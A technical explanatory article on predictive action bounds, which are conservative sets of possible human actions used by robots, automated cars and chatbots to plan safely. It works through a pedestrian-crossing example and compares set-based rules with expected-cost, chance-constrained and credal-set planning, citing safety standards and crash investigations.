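# Predictive action bounds: conservative sets of human actions for safe planning

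## What a predictive action bound is

A predictive action bound is a rule that takes an AI system's current picture of a situation and returns the set of actions a person might plausibly take next. The system then chooses behaviour that avoids unacceptable outcomes whichever of those actions the person takes. Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac named the idea and gave it a general definition in *Human-AI Safety* (2024), drawing on older work about robots and cars that move among people.

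Predictive action bounds address the problem that a machine can observe what people do but not how they decide. A car's sensors can detect where a pedestrian stands and which way she faces, but not whether she intends to step off the kerb. A chatbot that gives advice has the same problem. In an example from Bajcsy and Fisac, a child who is home alone asks a chatbot how to make popcorn, and it says to put the kernels in a bowl and microwave them. The answer is harmless unless the child picks a metal bowl. Both the car and the chatbot have to act before the person does, so each needs some account of what the person might do.

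### A person at a crossing

Suppose a robot must decide whether to set off at once on a route that crosses a walkway. It would occupy the crossing point from 1 to 3 seconds after setting off. A person is standing 4 m from that point. The person picks one of five actions and keeps to it, and the choice depends on whether they are heading for door A or door B.

| Action | Reaches the crossing point | Probability if heading for A | Probability if heading for B |
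|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | never | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Walk ahead at 1 m/s | after 4 s | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Turn left | never | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Turn right | never | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Run ahead at 2 m/s | after 2 s | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The robot gives door A a probability of 0.8. If the robot sets off at once, it clears the crossing a second before someone walking would arrive, so it would meet only someone running there.

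### The vocabulary

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, sets out the terms control engineers use for problems like this one. The *state* is the set of quantities needed to predict how the situation will develop. At the crossing, it consists of the positions and speeds of the robot and the person. An *action* is whatever an agent chooses at a given moment, such as running. Bajcsy and Fisac also count a typed question, a thumbs-down or an online purchase as an action. A *policy* is the rule that determines an agent's action from its situation. The robot's policy is its program, while the *human policy*, which turns the person's beliefs and aims into actions, is the unknown in the problem.

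The robot also has only evidence about the true state. Its *information state* is everything it currently represents about the world, the person and the interaction so far. At the crossing, that includes the measured distance of 4 m and the 0.8 for door A. For a chatbot, Bajcsy and Fisac mean the internal encoding that a language model computes from the conversation history.

The *failure set* contains the situations that must never occur, such as the robot and the person being at the crossing point together. For systems that talk to people, Bajcsy and Fisac also include financial ruin and psychological harm. They distinguish the true failure set, which concerns the world and the person's inner condition, from an inferred failure set, which contains the information states in which the AI assesses that a failure may have happened. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision, but a chatbot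 may get no sign that its racist remark hurt someone. Their framework defines safety as staying out of the inferred set, so the analysis leaves out any harm the AI cannot recognise.

The last term is the *operational design domain*, which engineers of self-driving cars made common. It is the stated set of conditions under which a system has to work safely, including the roads, the weather, the time of day and the behaviour of people nearby. Hsu and colleagues use it to answer the familiar complaint that engineers who offer safety guarantees are promising absolute safety. They read a guarantee as a conditional claim that a particular kind of catastrophe will not happen in the listed circumstances, with no promise about any others. The list could include the condition that nobody runs in the area.

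### The definition

Write $\mathcal{Z}^{AI}$ for all the information states the AI could be in and $\mathcal{A}^{H}$ for all the actions open to the person. Bajcsy and Fisac define the predictive action bound as a map

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}}^{H} : \mathcal{Z}^{AI} \rightrightarrows \mathcal{A}^{H}.$$

The double arrow means that the map is set-valued, so it maps each information state $z$ to a set of actions, $\hat{\mathcal{A}}^{H}(z)$. The actions in this set are called *allowable*, which means that the safety analysis accounts for them, not that the person has permission to take them. The plan must stay safe if the person takes any allowable action. The safety guarantee does not cover actions outside the set, and a case in which the person takes one is called an *escape*.

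The definition doesn't fix the size of the set. At one end, $\hat{\mathcal{A}}^{H}(z)$ equals $\mathcal{A}^{H}$, so the person might do anything. Bajcsy and Fisac call this maximally conservative. Towards the other end, the set contains only what they call normative behaviour. Their example is a bound that excludes recklessness, meaning that the person takes a harmful action while aware, as far as the AI can tell, of its consequences. In the popcorn example, the set would include using the metal bowl at first. Once the chatbot has explained that metal sparks in a microwave and the child has said they understand, a designer who accepts this rule can remove that action from the set.

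At the crossing, the maximally conservative bound contains all five actions. One of them is "run", so the robot may not set off at once. Take "run" out and each of the four remaining actions is compatible with an immediate start. The decision turns entirely on whether the designer admits an action that 3% of people take. (Shrink the set further, to "walk ahead" alone, and it becomes an ordinary prediction of the single likeliest action.)

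A bound covers one step. Over several steps, each action changes the information state and therefore the bound. The *reachable set* contains every state the person could be in at a given later time if each action came from the bound at that step. In the crossing example, the person keeps to one choice, so a single step is enough. In general, the AI has to plan as if against an opponent who may choose the worst allowed action at every step.

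### Why the bound depends on the AI's state

Bajcsy and Fisac make the bound depend on the information state, which is always available to the AI. The AI could not use a rule that took the person's inner state as input, because it does not have access to that state. A commuter late for a train, a toddler and somebody reading a phone might all act differently, but these differences affect the bound only through the information state.

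They describe this as two steps. The information state leaves open a range of inner states the person could be in, $\hat{\mathcal{Z}}^{H}(z)$, and each of these goes with certain actions that the operational design domain permits. The bound collects them all:

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}}^{H}(z) = \bigcup_{\hat{z}^{H} \in \hat{\mathcal{Z}}^{H}(z)} \hat{\mathcal{A}}^{H}(\hat{z}^{H}).$$

Adding a candidate inner state can only enlarge this union, so the bound widens with acknowledged uncertainty and narrows with evidence, as it should. It also narrows when misplaced confidence leads to candidates being left out.

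Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, measured both effects with a simulated car and a person crossing the road, either on foot or on a Segway (a self-balancing scooter). In their model, a pedestrian crosses at up to 2 m/s and a Segway rider at up to 8 m/s. The car keeps the faster movements in the bound while it gives "Segway rider" a probability of at least 0.2, removes them if the probability falls below 0.2, and restores them if it rises again to that level. The scheme assumes that before the person takes an action, the car already gives at least the threshold probability to some type of person who would take it. Hu and colleagues call this the inference hypothesis.

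When the simulated person acted consistently with that hypothesis, the learning car had no failures in 1,000 trials and completed its drive in 4.73 seconds on average. A car that guarded against both types throughout also had no failures but took 6.27 seconds. Hu and colleagues then let the person act like types the learning car had given a probability as low as 0.05. The learning car failed in 3.3% of these trials, while the car that guarded against both types still had no failures. The learning car's time saving of about 1.5 seconds depended on it inferring the person's type correctly and in time.

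The central theorem in Bajcsy and Fisac's paper has the same condition. It guarantees that the AI stays out of the inferred failure set for any human behaviour inside the bound, but the AI computes the bound from its own information state. If that state is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds, and the AI gets no warning because the plan still passes every check it can run. Hu (2026) argues in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* that, for robots generally, a control policy that would be safe with perfect information can fail catastrophically when the inference behind it is mistaken or just late. He proposes certifying such a system only for situations where its inference is likely to be reliable.

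One example of a misreading is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). The software first labelled her a vehicle, then changed the label several times, and never predicted that her path would cross the car's. It never classified her as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk. The investigators wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Streetsblog SF, 2019). A bound that took its actions from those labels would also have failed. If only people at crosswalks count as pedestrians,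 the set for the object ahead never includes "walk across this lane", and treating the actions in the set carefully does not help.

An information state can also be incomplete. On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to the NTSB's preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). In a statement carried by Fox News' *Driverless Waymo vehicle strikes child in California* (2026), Waymo said that the child came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV, and that the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. A bound on the actions of detected people does not cover a child the sensors have not yet detected. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), noted that it was drop-off time and that there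 were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A bound could use clues like these to allow for a child behind a parked car, but only if it takes the whole information state as its input rather than just the list of tracked pedestrians.

A bound that no person ever escapes is not enough for safety, because the robot can still be wrong about where the actions in it lead. Suppose the person at the crossing stands 2 m away, but the robot's information state puts them at 4 m. If they walk ahead at an ordinary pace, they arrive after 2 seconds and meet the robot, even though "walk ahead" was in the bound. Other errors cause frequent escapes but no harm. If the robot treats door A as certain, it might leave out "turn left" because that action has a probability of only 2%. A person who in fact wants door B turns left three times in four, so they will often escape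 the bound, but the path to the left never meets the robot.

### Where the idea came from

The earliest bounds of this kind were physical limits. They grew out of the theory of games between moving opponents, which Rufus Isaacs was developing at the RAND Corporation in 1954. In work on aircraft collision avoidance, as Bajcsy and Fisac recount, the operational design domain specifies how much thrust and what angle of attack each aircraft can apply. The analysis guards against anything the other aircraft could do within those limits, so it doesn't need a theory of how the other pilot thinks.

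This treatment works poorly for pedestrians because a person can turn on the spot. The area they could reach is a disc that grows with time, and in a corridor it soon leaves the robot nowhere to go. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) objected in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* that such worst-case sets are overly conservative, typically ignore what the robot has observed of the person, and make the robot much less efficient.

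Engineers therefore looked for defensible ways to make the set smaller. Bajcsy and Fisac sort the attempts into rules that designers write by hand, models of how people plan, and data. Shih (2019) used data in *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior*. Eight participants steered a simulated vehicle around a robot vehicle, and a model trained on human steering identified the likely control inputs at each moment. The lowest and highest of these inputs became the limits of the person's actions. Widening the limits by increasing margins produced nested reachable sets. The smallest set had to contain some minimum share of the real trajectories, and the largest served as the worst case.

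Bansal and colleagues used a set that changes with the robot's belief. They replaced earlier predictors' probability distribution over the person's next action with a set of "allowable human actions", which contains every action with enough probability under the current belief, and they treated all actions in the set alike. *Deception Game*, which Bajcsy and Fisac both worked on, also uses a belief-dependent bound. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on AI assistance in motor racing, describes this family of methods as adjusting the operational design domain when the robot's uncertainty about the person changes.

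Bajcsy and Fisac broadened the idea in 2024. In their definition, the information state can be a language model's inner encoding, and the person's action can be a message or a purchase. They offered this as a roadmap, which has not yet been fully carried out. In a 2025 follow-up, *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, built safety mechanisms for language-model agents and tested one on advising a driver in words. The driver was a second language model with a fixed policy. They ran two versions of it, one of which heeded advice only when it sounded urgent. Each test therefore assumed one particular way of responding, whereas the 2024 definition uses a set of allowable actions.

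## Choosing between a set of actions and a probability distribution

Many robots that work near people already run a model that assigns a probability to each action a person might take next. Replacing those probabilities with a set of allowable actions discards information, so a designer should have a reason for doing it. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how the robot uses predictions to make decisions.

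### Three rules at the crossing

Suppose the robot at the crossing can only choose how long to wait before setting off, and can't change its plan afterwards. If it starts at once, it meets a runner but not a walker. A wait just long enough to let the runner pass puts the robot in front of the walker, who arrives after 4 seconds. The robot therefore has to let both go by, which means waiting about 3.5 seconds, including a half-second margin.

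Write $D(u)$ for the delay under plan $u$, and let $F(u,a)$ be 1 if the plan and the person's action $a$ lead to a conflict and 0 if they don't. The robot in information state $z$ gives the action a probability $p(a \mid z)$. The designer values a conflict at $C$ seconds of delay. One rule is to minimise expected cost:

$$\min_u \; D(u) + C\sum_a p(a \mid z)\,F(u,a).$$

Running has a probability of 0.03, so starting at once has an expected loss of $0.03C$, compared with 3.5 for waiting. The two are equal at $C = 3.5/0.03$, or about 117 seconds, so the robot should go if $C$ is lower and wait if it is higher. A value of 117 seconds may be far too high for a conflict that makes somebody break stride, but nobody would set $C$ that low for a broken leg, so in that case the robot waits.

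Another rule puts a ceiling $\varepsilon$ on the probability of failure:

$$\min_u \; D(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a p(a \mid z)\,F(u,a) \le \varepsilon.$$

Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, use a rule of this kind for a robot near people who may not have noticed it or may not take care. In their simulations the collision probability may not exceed 0.05 at any predicted time step. The same ceiling at the crossing would let the robot start at once however bad a conflict was, because 0.03 is under the limit. A ceiling of 0.01 would make it wait. (A limit per step is also looser than it looks. Five steps in a row with a 5% risk at each come to almost 23%.)

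The predictive action bound goes with a rule that contains neither $C$ nor $p$:

$$\min_u \; D(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(u,a) = 0 \;\text{ for every } a \in \hat{\mathcal{A}}^{H}(z).$$

The robot's choice between waiting 3.5 seconds and starting at once still depends on whether "run" is in the set, but no longer on the value of a conflict.

### Why a designer might drop the numbers

Estimates of the probabilities of rare acts are usually poor. Suppose the 3% came from watching 100 people at this crossing, three of whom ran. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate is then about 0.6% to 8.5%, which puts the break-even value of a conflict anywhere from about 41 to 560 seconds. Both ranges assume that the next person resembles the 100 observed.

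Some predicted probabilities are not based on any count of what people did. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh's robot predicts people with an equal mixture of a person who heads sensibly for a goal and a person who picks at random among 25 velocities. Every velocity that the sensible person would not choose therefore gets a probability of 2%. That figure follows from the mixing weight and the length of the list of velocities, which Amiri and Hosseinzadeh say they drew up intuitively, and a shorter list would make it higher.

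A planner that only has to separate likely actions from unlikely ones can tolerate large errors in these probabilities. Bansal and colleagues consider a cut-off $\delta$ such that every action with a probability of at least $\delta$ for the actual person also has at least $\delta$ under the robot's belief. The predicted region then contains every place the person could reach through a series of likely actions, even if all the individual probabilities are wrong. At the crossing, a cut-off of 1% keeps all five actions whether the robot gives door A a probability of 0.8 or 0.2, although the probability of walking ahead is 0.59 under the first belief and 0.26 under the second.

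They tested this with a person who walked to a spot midway between the two goals the robot knew about. In simulation, a robot that used the full probability distribution put too little weight on the middle ground and collided with the person, while the robot that used the set went round safely. Its model let the person's heading vary widely around the direction of each goal (with a standard deviation of 45 degrees), so walking straight ahead still counted as likely. A TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, gave the same result with a human participant. The scenario suits the method, since the unmodelled goal lay between two modelled ones. Turning round and walking away from both would probably have fallen below the cut-off.

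Bajcsy and Fisac also give two reasons, unrelated to accuracy, to prefer a set. They argue that a safety mechanism that never ranks people's likely responses is harder to repurpose for manipulating them, and that a large set covers people whose behaviour departs from the dominant pattern in the training data. They test neither claim, and the second holds only if the designer's set contains what those people do.

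### What the set loses

Under the set rule, the robot treats running, which has a 3% probability, the same as walking ahead, which 70% of people heading for door A do. This is harmless as long as some plan is safe against both. But suppose the robot must set off within 1.5 seconds, perhaps because it is blocking a fire door. If it leaves at once, it meets a runner. Waiting 1.5 seconds lets the runner pass, but the robot then meets a walker. Every remaining plan fails against some action in the set, so the set rule gives no basis for choosing between them. A robot that uses the probabilities can choose to leave at once, because the risk is 3%, compared with 59% at 1.5 seconds.

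Actions outside the set cause the opposite problem, because a set planner gives them no weight, however bad the outcome. If the set excludes "run", the robot starts at once, even if the designer sets the cost of a conflict at a million seconds. An expected-cost planner would still give the unlikely conflict some weight and would wait, because the expected cost is then 30,000 seconds for starting and 3.5 for waiting.

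Any set of actions tighter than the physical limits rests on a view of what people are likely to do. A designer can rule out a pedestrian moving at 30 m/s without knowing any frequencies, but one who leaves out "run" because only 3% of people do it has made a judgement of probability, though a coarser one than a full distribution. Bajcsy and Fisac partly concede this. They describe the human in their analysis as a worst case rather than a statistically calibrated model. They also expect systems built on learned models to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which leaves room for very rare events with dramatic consequences.

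So a designer who uses a set still has to reason about probability, but has less to get right. They only have to make a yes-or-no judgement about each action, whereas the other rules require a number.

### Sets of probability distributions

A designer who distrusts the figure of 3% but doesn't want to discard it can use a range of probabilities that includes it. This idea predates its use in robotics. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B also holds 100 red and black balls, but in unknown proportions. People can win $100 by correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one urn. They don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer betting on urn A to betting on urn B.

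No single probability fits these choices. Somebody who would rather bet on black from A than black from B must think black has less than an even chance in B. The same reasoning applies to red, and the two chances then add up to less than one. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that the person has too little information about urn B to form one prior (a probability distribution held before seeing evidence), considers a set of them, and judges each bet by the worst. An act $f$ then has the value

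$$J(f) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \int u(f)\, dP,$$

where $u$ measures how good an outcome is and $\mathcal{C}$ is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member. Decision theorists call such a set a *credal set*.

They prove that a person chooses in this way exactly when their preferences satisfy a short list of axioms. Most are standard, but two are unusual. The first, uncertainty aversion, requires that if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. In urn B, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is a hedge. The second, certainty-independence, requires that mixing each of two acts with the same guaranteed outcome, in the same proportion, doesn't change their ranking.

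At the crossing, this rule applies to costs instead of utilities, so the robot picks the plan with the lowest worst-case expected cost across the distributions in its set. The delay it will accept to avoid a conflict then depends on how much uncertainty the set represents.

| Assumed probability of running | The robot waits if a conflict is worth more than |
|---|---|
| exactly 3% | 117 s |
| somewhere from 0.6% to 8.5% | 41 s |
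| anything from 0 to 100% | 3.5 s |

The top row is ordinary expected cost. In the bottom row, the worst distribution makes running certain, which gives the set rule if the designer also requires that a conflict never happen. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) explains that, in general, a credal set with a single member gives expected utility and the set of all distributions represents complete ignorance. A predictive action bound is between these extremes because it stands for every distribution that gives weight only to allowable actions.

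A planner with a set of priors does not have to choose by the worst case. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes a choice that is at least as good under every prior in the set from one that only has a better worst case. With the range from 0.6% to 8.5%, starting at once is better under every prior if a conflict counts as less than 41 seconds of delay, and waiting is better under every prior if it counts as more than about 560 seconds. Between those values, the better choice depends on the prior, and the robot waits because someone chose a pessimistic rule, not because of a finding about pedestrians.

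Engineers use the same construction for decisions in several steps. A *Markov decision process* is a model in which each action moves the world to a new state with given probabilities. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, point out that the best plan is often very sensitive to those probabilities, which people have to estimate from data. They replace each distribution over next states with a set $\mathcal{P}(s,u)$ and work backwards from the last step:

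$$v_t(s) = \min_u \Big( c_t(s,u) + \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,u)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, v_{t+1}(s') \Big).$$

Here $c_t(s,u)$ is the immediate cost of action $u$ in state $s$, and $v_t(s)$ is the lowest expected total cost that the planner can guarantee from that state onward. The inner maximum selects the most harmful distribution in the set. With suitable sets, the calculation takes only slightly longer than the ordinary one. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that giving each probability its own interval can represent the statistical uncertainty badly and make the plan very cautious. Their sets instead contain the distributions that are close to the frequencies in the data, as measured by a standard divergence.

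Sets of distributions can shrink gradually as evidence comes in. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* builds the set from past observations so that it contains the true probabilities with a confidence chosen in advance. If the designer at the crossing had watched 1,000 people and seen 30 run, the interval would narrow to roughly 2% to 4.3%, and the value at which the robot starts to wait would rise from 41 seconds to about 80. A set of actions can't change gradually, because it either includes "run" or doesn't.

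### When the truth is outside every hypothesis

Even a set of distributions may not contain the right one. This concern motivates infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making from AI alignment research. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa argue that an agent can't exactly model a world that includes itself and other agents more complex than it, but it can still learn some of that world's properties. Each hypothesis is therefore a set of possibilities, and the agent plans as if an opponent called Murphy picks the worst one for the agent.

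They also found that a plain set of distributions is not enough when the agent has to update on what it observes. In their example, the agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". In one possible world, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Before the toss, always saying "tails" guarantees 0.5 on average, while matching the coin guarantees only 0.25. If the coin then lands heads and the agent considers only what can still happen, either answer might earn 0, so the two look equally good and the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. Infra-Bayesian updating fixes this by keeping track, for each possible world, of the value the agent would have earned if the coin had landed the other way.

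*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) implements the theory for very simple problems. In one, the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, one that gives a reward 70% of the time and one that does so 30% of the time. In a "risky" world, the better lever also sometimes gives a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent guarded against both kinds of world without assigning a probability to the world being risky.

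When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's catastrophe rate was 0.04, against 0.65 for an ordinary Bayesian agent that believed only 1% were risky. But a Bayesian agent with the correct belief did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one, so the whole advantage came from the other agent's wrong prior. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent fell short of the best possible policy by a median of 39.6 points, against 0.4 for the Bayesian agent with the correct belief. Pulling the poorer lever about 99 times would lose as much. The experiment involved no people, and a prior that wrong is an extreme test, but it does measure the losses from both too little caution and too much.

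### A set of plausible human policies

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies worst-case reasoning to human behaviour for a different purpose, which is imitation. Its program tries to act as a particular person would, and can hand any decision back to that person. It weights a large collection of candidate human policies by how well they fit the person's past choices, and considers only those with enough weight. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the program asks the person to decide.

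The two columns of the crossing table can serve as two candidate policies, one for each door. The lowest probabilities are 0.05 for standing, 0.15 for walking ahead, 0.02 for each turn and 0.03 for running, which add up to 0.27. An imitator that treats both policies as plausible would act by itself 27% of the time and ask for help the other 73%. A robot that has to keep out of this person's way should instead use the *highest* probability that any plausible policy gives to each action that could hurt somebody. Underestimating an action's probability is reckless for a planner, though it is cautious for an imitator because the person takes over.

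Cohen and colleagues prove that the program asks for help less and less often, and that an event which would be extremely unlikely if the person were acting stays unlikely when the imitator acts. In a toy simulation of a travel agent with fussy clients, the program chose among about half a million candidate policies and asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps. No client left in any of the 20 runs. Both the proofs and the simulation assume that the person's true policy is among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many real settings and list among the main weaknesses of their results. A predictive action bound needs only the weaker assumption that the person's next action is in the set.

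### Which rule fits which problem

Expected cost suits harms that a designer can reasonably trade against delay, such as a delivery robot occasionally making someone break stride, provided the probabilities come from counting people in similar places. A ceiling on the probability of failure suits an operator who has to meet a stated accident rate, but the model must be accurate at that scale. A ceiling of one in a million is not meaningful if the smallest probability in the model is a 2% that came from a mixing weight. When observations are limited, it makes more sense to judge each plan by the worst distribution in a set.

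A set of actions is suitable when the failure is unacceptable and the robot has a practical plan that is safe whichever action in the set the person takes. The crossing meets both conditions, since waiting delays the robot by 3.5 seconds. A car on a motorway may have no such plan, because stopping there is also dangerous.

A planner can also combine the rules. Bajcsy and Fisac separate people's critical needs, which they treat as constraints, from their values, which go into the objective. Probabilities then don't affect which plans count as safe, but the planner can still use them to choose among the safe plans. Suppose the robot at the crossing also has a detour that never leads to a conflict. It takes 2 extra seconds, or 6 if the person turns left and gets in the way. If the probability of door A is 0.8, the detour adds 2.7 seconds on average, which is less than waiting would add. If the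 probability is 0.2, the detour adds 4.4 seconds on average, and the robot should wait. If the robot takes the detour because it thinks door A is likely, but the person is heading for door B, it loses about a second and a half on average compared with waiting, and nobody gets hurt.

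## Deciding what to assume about people

Leaving an action out of a predictive action bound means assuming that nobody will take it. Building a bound therefore starts with a list of assumptions and a reason for each. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, drew up such a list for automated cars. Each entry has a description in words, a formula, adjustable parameters, and a source, such as a law of physics, a technical standard or an article of the international convention on road traffic. Their program computes the area that a road user could reach under each group of assumptions and keeps only where these areas overlap, so adding an assumption can shrink the final area but never enlarge it.

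The weakest assumptions are about what bodies and vehicles can physically do. Stronger ones are about what people ought to do, whether they will react to danger, and what they know and intend. This order is only rough, because a low enough assumed top speed can rule out more actions than a traffic rule does.

### Physical limits

A limit on speed or acceleration removes the places a person could not reach in time, whatever they wanted. If a person starts from rest, accelerates at no more than $a$ and never exceeds the speed $v$, the earliest they can reach a point at distance $d$ is

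$$T = \frac{d}{v} + \frac{v}{2a},$$

provided they have room to get up to full speed. Koschi and Althoff's default limits for a pedestrian are 2.0 m/s and 1.0 m/s². For a trial in a car park, where their test car had to stop for a pedestrian, they used 2.0 m/s² instead. That difference would matter at the crossing, where the person is 4 m away and the robot needs 3 seconds to get clear.

| Assumed limits on the person | Earliest arrival | May the robot set off at once? |
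|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s, reached instantly | 2.0 s | no |
| 1.6 m/s, reached instantly | 2.5 s | no |
| 2.0 m/s, acceleration up to 2.0 m/s² | 2.5 s | no |
| 2.0 m/s, acceleration up to 1.0 m/s² | 3.0 s | only just |

An adult can run much faster than 2 m/s, so this is not a physical limit in the strict sense. Koschi and Althoff attribute their speed limits to physical law together with ISO 13855, a standard for placing safeguards around machines. The current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), from the International Organization for Standardization. It covers devices such as light beams that stop a machine when somebody walks through them. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the basic formula for the distance $S$ between the safeguard and the danger:

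$$S = K\,T + D_{DS} + Z.$$

Here $T$ is the time from when the safeguard reacts until the machine is safe, and $K$ is the person's approach speed, which is 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for arm movements. $D_{DS}$ allows for how far someone can reach before the safeguard reacts, and $Z$ allows for things like measurement error. If a press takes half a second to stop and people are assumed to walk, the first term places the light beam 0.8 m away. Someone who runs through the beam at 4 m/s covers that distance in 0.2 seconds, while the press is still moving.

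ISO leaves this person out deliberately. The standard doesn't cover running, jumping or falling, and it applies only to the protection of people aged 14 and over. ISO's evidence for the speeds is that they are "time tested and proven in practical experience". The companion standard for industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers workplaces that are closed to the public and admit only working adults. A factory can enforce some of these strong assumptions with a locked door and a rule against running. A street can't be controlled in this way, so a designer who uses the machinery standard's 1.6 or 2.0 m/s there needs a new reason for the number.

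(The editions also need checking. The 2024 machinery standard added a calculation for moving machines when nobody knows which direction a person will come from. It includes the distance the machine itself travels before it stops. The robot standard came out three months later, but it still cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, and under its own terms only the cited edition applies.)

Children, joggers and people on scooters all exceed a 2 m/s speed limit. During four drives on public roads around Munich, Koschi and Althoff's car recorded pedestrians exceeding the assumed speed limit in 5.83% of cases and the assumed acceleration limit in 6.91%. They attributed most violations of their assumptions to measurement error or gaps in the car's map, so these figures don't show how often people actually ran.

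Raising the limits until nobody can break them creates other dangers, especially when the car plans for people it can't see. Koschi and Althoff add "phantom" road users at the edge of the sensors' view, wherever someone hidden could emerge and affect the car. A phantom pedestrian may face any direction and move at any speed up to the limit. *Don't double it* (2026) describes earlier methods that went further, such as assuming that an infinitely long vehicle would come out of the hidden area at maximum speed. A car that plans this way can get stuck in dense traffic, or behave so unpredictably that it becomes a hazard to others.

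### Rules and duties

Assuming that drivers obey traffic law excludes many more actions. A driver who respects right of way won't turn across an oncoming car, so the oncoming car can cross a junction without guarding against every vehicle in sight. Koschi and Althoff assume that other drivers stay on the road, keep out of lanes meant for oncoming traffic, don't reverse, give way where they must, and exceed the speed limit by no more than 20%.

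They also assume that nobody merges too closely in front of the automated car. In its simpler form, their minimum gap is

$$d = \frac{v_e^2}{2a_e} - \frac{v^2}{2a} + v_e\,T_e,$$

where $v_e$, $a_e$ and $T_e$ are the automated car's speed, hardest braking and reaction time, and $v$ and $a$ are the other vehicle's speed and hardest braking. If both cars travel at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², a reaction time of 1 second gives a gap of 20 m. If the merging car is doing 15 m/s, the gap has to be about 31 m. A driver who squeezes into 15 m has taken an action outside the bound.

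Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, uses distances in a similar way. As Koschi and Althoff describe it, RSS uses the safe distances in specific driving situations to determine who is responsible for a collision. These distances therefore determine both how much room the car keeps and who is held responsible for a crash.

The case for using the law is that most people follow most of it and everyone has had notice of it, but legal duties don't show how people actually behave. The allowance for 20% speeding already reflects this. Koschi and Althoff also note that pedestrians often ignore the priority of vehicles, so they provide a separate prediction for pedestrians who step into the road. Uber's software in Tempe had no such provision for people away from crosswalks. Young children may not know the rules, and drunk or distracted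 drivers know them but break them anyway. IEEE's *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022) concludes that automated cars can't rely on obedience to traffic rules alone and must also consider what other road users can reasonably be expected to do.

IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, deals with the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. It defines the minimum assumptions about them that developers must consider in a set of driving scenarios. According to the working group that wrote it, the standard does not cover errors of perception or prediction, and following it does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. An amendment, which IEEE lists as approved in 2025, keeps the same limits.

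Developers still have to supply the numbers, so two manufacturers can make the same kinds of assumption and arrive at bounds of quite different sizes. Guidance from IEEE (2024) describes how to find values that suit the scenario, update them as it unfolds and check them by analysing how they affect the safety model's behaviour. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) followed the method in the 2022 standard and derived limits on road users' movements from driving data. Other work, including *Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees* (Chen, Rosolia and colleagues), trains a neural network to predict the set of possible movements directly.

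### Dropping a rule that someone has broken

Once a driver has broken a rule, it is no longer reasonable to assume that the driver will follow it. Koschi and Althoff's program therefore checks every road user against the list of rules in each planning cycle. If a road user exceeds a numerical limit, the program replaces that limit with the measured value plus a margin. If a road user breaks a yes-or-no rule, the program switches that rule off. Both changes apply only to that road user.

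If the speed limit is 50 km/h, the 20% allowance means the program first assumes that a driver will stay below 60 km/h. If it then measures 70 km/h, it raises that driver's assumed maximum to 75 km/h. It also stops assuming that a driver on the wrong side of the road will return to the correct side. *SPOT*, CommonRoad's web page for the software, explains that each change enlarges the driver's reachable set and leaves the automated car less room.

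The program ran in a BMW test car on the four 17 km drives near Munich and made predictions in 29,818 planning steps. A planner could find a collision-free path in all but a few situations. Koschi and Althoff computed those paths afterwards because the authorities had not yet approved the planner to steer on public roads. The drives show that the sets leave a car enough room in ordinary traffic, but not how other people would respond to a car that drove this way.

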